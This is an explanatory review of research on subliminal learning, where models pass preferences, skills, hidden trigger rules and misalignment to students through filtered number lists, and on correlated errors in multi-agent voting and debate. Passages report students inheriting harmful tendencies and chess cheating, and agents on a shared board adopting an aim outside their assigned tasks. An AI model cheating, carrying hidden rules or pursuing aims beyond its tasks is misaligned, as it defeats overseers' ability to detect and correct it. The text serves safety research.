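Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which Nature published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, they used a system prompt to tell the teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format, which removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then fine-tuned a fresh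 copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no assigned favourite. The second student is a control, because fine-tuning a model on lists of numbers might change its answers about animals regardless of which model wrote the lists. The researchers also compared both students with the original model.

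The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Teachers also passed on harmful tendencies. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, began to give harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In the maths version, the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

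Cloud and colleagues themselves read many of the examples that passed the filter and found no faint references to owls that could explain the preference. Asking a language model to identify the trait from the data didn't work reliably, and neither did putting examples in a model's context.

That last test shows how this differs from open persuasion in a conversation. The lists contain no argument to accept or reject, and reading them has little effect. The student's preference comes from the changes that training makes to its weights, so it remains after the lists are gone. Warning agents to refuse requests to pass an idea on stopped self-spreading instructions in their memory files, but it would not help here because the lists contain no request. *Thought Virus* reports a related but fading effect among agents that only exchange messages.

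The preference also affects tasks other than answering questions about favourite animals. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student as the part of an image generator that reads the user's request. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often than it did with the original model. They also developed a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, so developers may be able to detect a trait by examining the model even when no one can find it in the training data.

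### Why the first step can't point away from the teacher

Transfer mostly failed in Cloud and colleagues' tests when the teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model.

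A theorem in the paper helps explain this. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical weights, and that the teacher takes one small training step toward a goal, such as naming owls. Its weights change by

Δ = −ε∇L

L is the teacher's loss, which falls as a model gets better at meeting the goal. ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and ε is a small positive number.

The step also slightly changes what the teacher writes in unrelated tasks, such as continuing a list of numbers. Let J be the table of how much each of those outputs changes when each weight changes. The outputs then shift by about JΔ. The student still has the original weights, and it now trains to match the shifted outputs. If its training minimises the squared difference, its first step is

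δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is another small positive number. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give this as the core of the theorem. The effect of the student's step on the teacher's goal follows in one line:

change in L ≈ ∇L · δ = −(η/ε) Δ · JᵀJΔ = −(η/ε) |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's loss on the teacher's goal either falls or stays the same. Even though the student has trained only on numbers, its preference for owls can't have weakened.

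Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's step changes them by 2 and 1, and the number outputs depend on the first weight minus the second. The teacher's outputs then shift by 2 − 1 = 1. Training the student on those outputs with a learning rate of η = 0.1 changes its weights by 0.1 and −0.1. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the student still moves toward the teacher overall, because 2 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.1 is positive.

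The argument assumes that both steps are small enough for straight-line approximations to hold and that the two models start with the same weights. If they started with different weights, the student would have its own table in place of J, so the result would no longer be a square and the change could go in either direction. Even with the same starting weights, the student learns nothing if JΔ is zero, meaning the teacher's new trait does not change the outputs the student sees.

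Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs for images of random noise. The student could then recognise digits, although it had never trained on images of them. When Zhang and Chen repeated the experiment, most students were nearly as accurate as their teachers.

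They also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained a student to copy only its outputs for handwritten digits. In a small, simple network, the student confused the clothes about 41% as often as its teacher did. In two networks of the type normally used for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion, evidently because the teacher's digit outputs barely reflected the change.

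Real training takes many steps, and the guarantee covers only the first. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square breaks down as the weights change, though part of the pull toward the teacher's goal remains. Zhang and Chen found that a larger change in the teacher helped the student at first but eventually made it learn less.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment. There, a system prompt gave the teacher its preference, and its weights never changed.

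### A preference as a direction

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover system prompts. They recorded a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) with the instruction "You love cats" in the system prompt, and again with a neutral prompt. The average difference between the two is a direction in the model's activity, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activity of an ordinary model makes that model behave more as if it loved cats.

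The researchers tested whether this direction carries the preference. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activity but kept the system prompt, the student acquired almost none of the teacher's preference. When they added the direction without the prompt, the student acquired the preference. Fine-tuning also shifted the student's activity in much the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference, and adding it to a copy that had not been fine-tuned made the copy favour the animal.

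On this account, the direction makes the model talk about cats and also makes some numbers slightly more likely, through accidental connections in that model's weights. The filter removes any talk of cats but leaves the numbers. The easiest way for the student to reproduce those numbers is to learn the direction, so it also picks up the preference for cats.

This predicts that if adding the direction for an animal doesn't make a model favour that animal, a student that learns the direction won't favour it either. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on each of three models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated favourite, and none of those preferences transferred. Adding the direction for peacocks did make the model favour them, and the student learned that preference after ten passes through the data, though not after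 two.

These accidental associations also explain why transfer between model families is weaker. A number tied to cats by accident in one model probably isn't tied to cats in another. Qwen's own directions helped it predict numbers written by Qwen teachers, but the directions from OLMo, a different model, made OLMo worse at predicting those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested the role of accident more directly by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's preferences but made transfer considerably stronger.

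The hidden signal can be simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so no number depended on the ones before it. In Pythia, a family of small research models, the random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models the share was only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal in those models must lie in how the numbers are arranged or how they depend on the prompt.

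Adding the student's direction to an untrained Qwen model didn't fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that this single direction is the whole explanation.

### How fragile the effect is

Most experiments on open-weight models fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions each change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

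They also found that how often the student expressed the preference depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on the output of a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, 19.9% when the prompt called the model ChatGPT, and 12.9% when the prompt was empty. So a preference in the weights may not show in every conversation, even though every copy of the model has it.

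The word "artifact" now looks too strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank of 1 named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. The fully trained student could also acquire the preference, but it needed far more new examples, and repeating a small set didn't have the same effect. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

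Feng and colleagues suggest that tighter limits on training favour simple solutions, and that the simple way to fit the numbers is to adopt the teacher's preference. This fits well with the idea of a single direction. In these experiments, penalties that kept a student close to its original weights made transfer stronger, although developers might expect them to protect the student.

Some apparent failures to pass on a preference may also be measurement errors. Many of the Qwen students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when responding to everyday requests, such as a request for a short story.

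Sharing a base model greatly helps preferences transfer from teacher to student, but it isn't strictly required. Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common, using models small enough to exist in several versions. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows some of their results.

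| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row had far more successes than chance would produce, but the gains were usually tiny when the teacher and student were different models. The medians also exclude unsuccessful runs, so they overstate the typical student's gain.

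Preferences pass between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a teacher that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Later work found that subtle traces of the preference survived the filter and that people and language models could often spot them. This kind of transfer is probably closer to ordinary learning from hints than transfer through numbers is.

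A trait can also last for more than one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, each student became the teacher of the next. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

### Related preferences move together

Training a student model on the output of a teacher that prefers one colour can make the student prefer a different colour. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourites in a category, such as colours, animals or cities, and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. They did this for 30 combinations of model, category and type of data, producing 900 students.

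In every combination, answers that resembled the teacher's favourite tended to become more likely along with it. A teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of the 900 cases (75.3%), at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

The teacher's favourite came first among the 30 possible answers in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% if the gains were random. Transfer therefore does favour the teacher's preferred answer, although another answer came first in most cases.

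In one case the teacher preferred vermilion. Early in training, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion all rose by similar amounts. By the end, the probability of "red" was about 54,000 times as high as in a control student (a gain of 10.89 on a natural logarithmic scale), while that of "vermilion" was only 1.2 times as high (a gain of 0.16). "Red" must have been a very rare answer to begin with, since no probability can exceed 100%. A developer who checked this student only for a preference for vermilion would have found almost no change.

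Zhao and Zhong also gave teachers two favourite colours at once. Preference for one colour rose while preference for the other fell in 22% of students when the two colours had similar directions in the model's activity, and in 58% when the directions were opposed.

### Skills and hidden rules

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could also inherit an ability. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday requests unrelated to counting or spelling, and a student trained on those answers reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. In a similar setup with a less effective form of LoRA, a student reached 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a control student whose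 teacher had not been trained to count letters.

A harder test used a skill that the student didn't have. The researchers generated a small neural network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to predict its results. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the results. A student was then trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with all digits removed, and its predictions explained 38%. A straight-line formula explains 27%, so the student had learned a little about the network's more complicated behaviour.

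This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or word fragments at each point. A student trained on the text alone learned to reply with four numbers, as the task required, but its predictions explained none of the variation. Developers sometimes train a student on these probabilities, but someone with access only to the teacher's text can't.

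Students could also inherit a hidden rule. One teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Its students trained only on numbers and the teacher's probabilities for them, but they answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never for other prompts. In another test, a teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it couldn't win fairly. Students trained on its numbers cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

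These results cast doubt on the idea that students learn only a single direction. The best steering vector the researchers found for counting letters reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with the student's 59.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right. A single direction may be enough to pass on a preference but not a skill. The results were more consistent with the idea that the student and teacher need related base models. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers counted letters no better than its control, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

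### Preferences in a judge's scores

In all these experiments, the student imitates the teacher's output. In reinforcement learning, a model instead makes several attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored well. The scores often come from another model acting as a judge. Liu's study of evaluation between agents did not train a model, but Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student on a judge's scores in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the judge's preference for a particular animal could pass to the student, even though the student never saw any text the judge had written.

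The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's original model that favoured one animal, such as the elephant, because of a system prompt or earlier fine-tuning. It scored each list by how likely it was to write that list itself. Each student had a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal, such as the tiger. Comparing the twins separates the effect of the judge's preference from the other effects of training.

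The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. They excluded two because the students wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the twins' preferences reliably differed in the same direction as their judges' preferences, including six in which the students wrote only numbers. In the two combinations where the researchers tested giving both twins the average of the judges' scores, the difference disappeared.

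The scores carried the preference through trivial features of the lists. Judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the name of their animal. With numbers, the animal in the system prompt made the judge slightly favor larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. This bias mostly stayed the same when the judge was told that it hated the animal, so it had little to do with affection.

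The effects were small. Across the 17 combinations, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between the twins by an average of 2% to 18%. In 12 of the combinations, the researchers also checked which animals the students named. The choice shifted in only two, and both shifts may be due to chance. Judges that liked rude or harsh answers also affected the Qwen students, but changed their implied choices between the two manners by at most one percentage point.

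The relationship between the models mattered here too. Judges from the other model family still favoured certain lists because of their animal, but not the lists that would have changed the student's preference, and none of the 46 combinations showed reliable transfer. Larger judges with 8 billion weights had no reliable effect either, even when they came from the student's own family. In ordinary post-training, judges usually grade an answer's quality rather than how likely they would be to write it, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

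## What this means for the reliability of multi-agent systems

When a view passes from one agent to another, whether through a message, a memory file or training, the agents become more alike. Developers often use several agents hoping that one will catch another's mistakes, but agents that think alike tend to make the same mistakes. Blocking all influence isn't a good solution, because an agent that never changes its views can't learn from the others.

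### What a copied vote is worth

Suppose five agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. Exactly three are right 31% of the time, four 36% and five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the other four copy the first agent, the majority is right only when the first agent is, which is 70% of the time. The same is true if only two copy it, because those three agents make up a majority.

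Most groups fall somewhere between independence and copying. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a group is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their votes, with each vote scored as right or wrong. At r = 0 the agents' mistakes are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are always right or wrong together. Five agents with r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent votes. A hundred such agents would count as slightly less than two, because the total cannot exceed 1/r.

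*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If each of n agents is right with probability p, the share of right votes has variance p(1 − p)/n when the votes are independent and p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n when each pair of votes has correlation r. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance as the n correlated votes.

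The formula therefore describes how much the share of right votes varies. Calculating how often the majority is right requires a further assumption about how mistakes cluster. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) assumes that some questions are harder for every agent and that difficulty follows a beta distribution. On that assumption, the five agents with r = 0.5 would reach a correct majority about 72% of the time, barely better than one agent. The paper itself examines sets of three trading signals from language models. Their correlation was 0.96, which made them worth 1.03 independent votes, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time instead of the 64.9% expected from independent signals.

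### Mistakes that agents already share

Agents can make the same mistakes without communicating. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the most common one among 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for nine independent models with the same error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

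People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. But models also share errors on questions with more settled answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

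The best single model in Kohli's study also matched or beat the majority on all three sets of items. But this comparison favours the single model, because the researchers could identify the best one only by marking the models' answers. A developer with no answer key might do better with a vote than with a model picked at random.

Agents also agree when they are all correct, so their agreement can make a group seem less independent than it is. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, almost the same as in the example with r = 0.5. However, the calculation appears to use the models' verdicts rather than their errors. If so, it counts some agreement on correct answers as lost independence.

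### Corrected and spoiled answers

Discussion can make agents' mistakes more alike and still make the group more accurate. For example, a group's first vote might be right on 70 of 100 questions. If discussion then corrects 15 of the wrong answers and makes 10 of the right ones wrong, the group ends up with 75 right answers.

The same habits could harm a stronger group, because it has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. Its members therefore have to be more selective about changing their answers. These agents correct half of their wrong answers and change one in seven of their right answers to wrong ones. If their first vote had been right on 84 of 100 questions, they would have corrected 8 answers and gotten 12 others wrong, and the total would have fallen to 80.

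In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared how groups of AI agents voted before and after two rounds of debate. They tested every three-agent combination of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and repeated each test five times with 100 questions. For five of the ten groups, the table shows the percentage of questions they got right before and after debate.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
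|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

After debate, all ten groups did worse on common sense, seven did worse on general knowledge, and four did worse on mathematics. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Individual agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of its peers shared it.

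These models are weak by current standards, and a larger study with similarly small models had a more favourable result. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions to groups of three copies of the same model. Each group voted before and after three rounds of discussion. In 6,525 debates between open-weight models, discussion changed 251 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 804 wrong answers, which raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points.

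Harder questions may explain part of the contrast with Wynn and colleagues' results. Llama 3.1 8B groups, for example, were right on only 51% of them before discussion, which left many wrong answers to correct. Some corrections also didn't overturn a real majority, because when all three agents disagreed, the researchers counted the alphabetically first answer as the group's choice. Discussion could then improve on an arbitrary pick.

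Accuracy can change little even when many answers change, because new errors and corrections offset each other. In one test with 200 questions, a group running on GLM-4.6 went from 76.0% to 75.5% after making six correct answers wrong and correcting five others. On another set of 198 questions, Mistral Small 4 groups made 20 correct answers wrong and corrected 21, while DeepSeek V4 Flash groups made 10 wrong and corrected 47.

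How often agents change their answers is also a poor predictor of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities, while Claude groups lost only 2.2%.

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues tested how much of the benefit came from peers by having groups of agents revise their answers after each agent saw only its own previous reply. When tied votes counted as wrong, these groups were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than groups that held a discussion. When ties instead earned the average score of a random choice between the tied answers, they ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Much of the benefit from peers therefore came from helping the group settle on a single answer.

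More capable models still change correct answers to wrong ones during discussion, though often fewer of them. In all 11 tests with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, discussion corrected some answers and made others wrong. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its first votes were more accurate, and discussion changed fewer answers in either direction. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that on logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong group consensus in 34.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the smaller Flash-Lite.

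Reliability also depends on the task. The small-model groups in *Physics of Agents* corrected more mathematics answers than they spoiled, but results are worse when agents check other people's claims or answers. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a single model's verdicts with those of a debating panel on three sets of fact-checking questions. Where the two verdicts differed, the panel was right 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of the time. These figures also depend on which single model the researchers used for comparison, so they don't measure the effect of debate alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers to problems were correct. When three of them disagreed at first, the one that was right switched to the others' verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

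### Separate answers, votes and consensus

The simplest safeguard is to have every agent answer before it sees anyone else's work. Otherwise, one agent writes a draft and the others often just polish it. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested this with groups of three Llama 3 8B agents on multi-step reasoning questions. Separate first drafts raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped conversing and saw only one another's latest solutions between rounds.

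Both methods made the agents' final answers less alike. Sharing only the reasoning behind the solutions made the answers more alike, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Telling agents to be more critical made no reliable difference.

Separate drafts take extra computing, since every agent must work out a full answer even when the first one is right. But they give the developer a record of the first vote, so the developer can count how many answers the discussion corrects and how many it spoils. Longer discussions are a worse use of the same computing. Accuracy fell slightly as Kaesberg and colleagues increased the number of rounds and rose slightly as they added agents, though they tested this on only one set of questions.

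A developer could also use the first vote and skip the discussion. In the 6,525 debates that Li and colleagues studied, this would have saved the 251 right answers that discussion turned wrong, but lost the 804 wrong answers that it corrected. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, they tested a narrower rule that restored the first answer whenever the majority changed in the first round. This saved 74 right answers and lost 56 corrections, but all the benefit came from a few models that turned unusually many right answers wrong.

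After a discussion, the group still has to choose an answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared voting with consensus, in which agents keep revising a shared answer until enough of them accept it. Consensus was better by an average of 2.8 points on three knowledge tests, and voting by 13.2 points on three reasoning tests.

The second figure is misleading because voting's lead varied widely between tests, from 26.4 points on murder mysteries to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on the third test. The small model often failed to follow the instructions for the murder mysteries when it worked alone or by consensus. Llama 3 70B didn't have this problem, and voting's large advantage disappeared when it was used. With this larger model, group discussion seldom beat a single agent that reasoned step by step.

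Consensus groups finished in 1.4 rounds on average and voting groups in 3.4, but the rules of the experiment didn't allow a vote before the third round. A vote on the first answers would take less computation than either. The form of the vote also matters. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of these votes ended without a decision.

For yes-or-no decisions, developers can also change how many votes an approval needs. If approving a faulty product is much worse than rejecting a good one, they might require four votes out of five instead of three. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models. Choosing the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority, even when the calculation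 treated errors as independent. The full method, which doesn't assume independence, reduced losses by 16%. A stricter threshold means rejecting more good cases, and no threshold can remove the errors that all the agents share.

### Mixing model families

There is only weak evidence that combining models from different developers makes their errors independent, although it seems a sensible way to avoid the blind spots that copies of one model share. Kohli's nine models came from seven families but were worth only 2.2 independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors in 15 small models' estimates of unknown quantities. The errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme cases, and were no more alike within a family than between families. Adding copies of a single model helped average out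 its random variation but not the error it tended to make on a given question.

When model families have their own typical mistakes, a large family can dominate the vote. If a group contains three models from one family and two from others, the three can win every vote they agree on. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that interpret images, proposes giving each family one vote. According to its analysis, this helps when errors are more alike within families than between them and every family is right more often than wrong. The drawback is that the system ignores some of the information in the larger family's answers.

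A mixed group can also be worse than its best member. In *SLMJury*, Qwen3-4B judged 87.8% of answers correctly on its own, but the best mixed group that included it scored 84.5% after debate. Wynn and colleagues found that adding a Mistral agent to two Llama agents led to large losses. Mixing can also make some agents easier to sway. Laustsen and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, unlike GPT-OSS 20B, was 13% to 27% more susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself.

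### Training agents to change their minds well

Asking agents to care about being right doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning correct answers. When Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, the agents abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without that instruction, or in many cases more often.

Training has worked better. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later in the conversation, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The right choice was to accept the other agent's answer in half of the training examples and to reject it in the other half.

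The table compares this balanced training with training on only one kind of example. It shows how often Llama 3.1 70B accepted false claims after several rounds of persuasion, and how accurate it was on trivia before and after someone asked, "Are you sure?"

| Training | Accepted false claims | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Only accepting | 86% | 65% | 56% |
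| Only resisting | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Balanced | 23% | 73% | 73% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion protected it best against false claims, but it then did badly when it needed to accept a correction. Its average accuracy on trivia also fell, with large differences between training runs. When the 70B model worked with a smaller Llama model, balanced training raised their joint accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. It also made the result depend much less on which model spoke first.

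This approach requires access to a model's weights, computing power for training and many questions with known answers. It doesn't work for most preferences, because they have no correct answer.

Developers can also leave the models unchanged and train a separate controller that decides which peers each agent receives messages from. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports that such a system improved accuracy and reduced the amount of text agents had to process. The system still requires training, and its developers have not yet extended it to open-ended work such as writing and planning.

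### Testing the whole system

Because how a model behaves on its own is a poor guide to how it will respond to its peers, Laustsen and colleagues recommend testing models in the combinations in which they will run. Seven models can fill three different roles in 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 ways, so a developer can realistically test only the few serious candidates. Each test also needs many questions. Over 200 questions, discussion spoiled six of the GLM-4.6 group's answers and corrected five, which is too few changes to show whether discussion helps or harms the group. A new version of any one model could also change the result, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

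Accuracy tests can also miss changes in what agents are trying to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July incident at OpenAI. It found that over 90% of 533 agents already active on a shared message board soon took up an aim that spread there, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A majority vote offers no protection when most voters share the aim. The system-prompt warning that stopped self-spreading instructions might not help either if agents adopt an aim just because their peers are pursuing it.

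### When agents stand in for the public

Some researchers use agents as stand-ins for people, for example to predict how a public debate might develop. They need the agents to change their minds as people would, even if the agents aren't right. If the result depends mainly on the choice of model, the researchers learn more about the model than about the public.

In one version of the electric-car discussion, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the agents group labels based on their starting views, told them what each group thought, and gave more weight to an agent's own group. The spread of views started at 0.47 on every model, and the table shows the spread after 20 rounds.

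| Model | Ordinary discussion | With group labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

A researcher who used only GPT-4.1 might conclude that group identity moves people's views further apart. The same experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol would suggest that people largely come to agree despite their group loyalties. The results don't show which conclusion is closer to the truth, because no human group held the same discussion.

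The choice of AI model can also affect which general theory of opinion the results seem to support. The researchers fitted several mathematical descriptions to the agents' ratings. For GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the description that fit best had agents move toward their peers while staying partly attached to their original view. For Gemini, it was usually a drift toward a common position, and for Claude Sonnet 5, a pull toward the extremes. The best descriptions for Gemini and Sonnet 5 changed on the second topic, a four-day working week, so these patterns aren't fixed properties of the models.

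The direction a simulated debate takes can also depend on the model, as the political drift in *Physics of Agents* did. A campaign that tested its message on a simulated public could mistake the model's own drift for the effect of the message.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues advise researchers to report which model they used, as they would report who took part in a survey, and ideally to repeat the experiment with other models. Repeating it multiplies the cost, and matching results from six models shouldn't count as six independent confirmations, because models that make the same mistakes on factual questions may also share misconceptions about people. Comparing the simulation with a real discussion among people would be a stronger test, but researchers often use agents to avoid the expense of such discussions.
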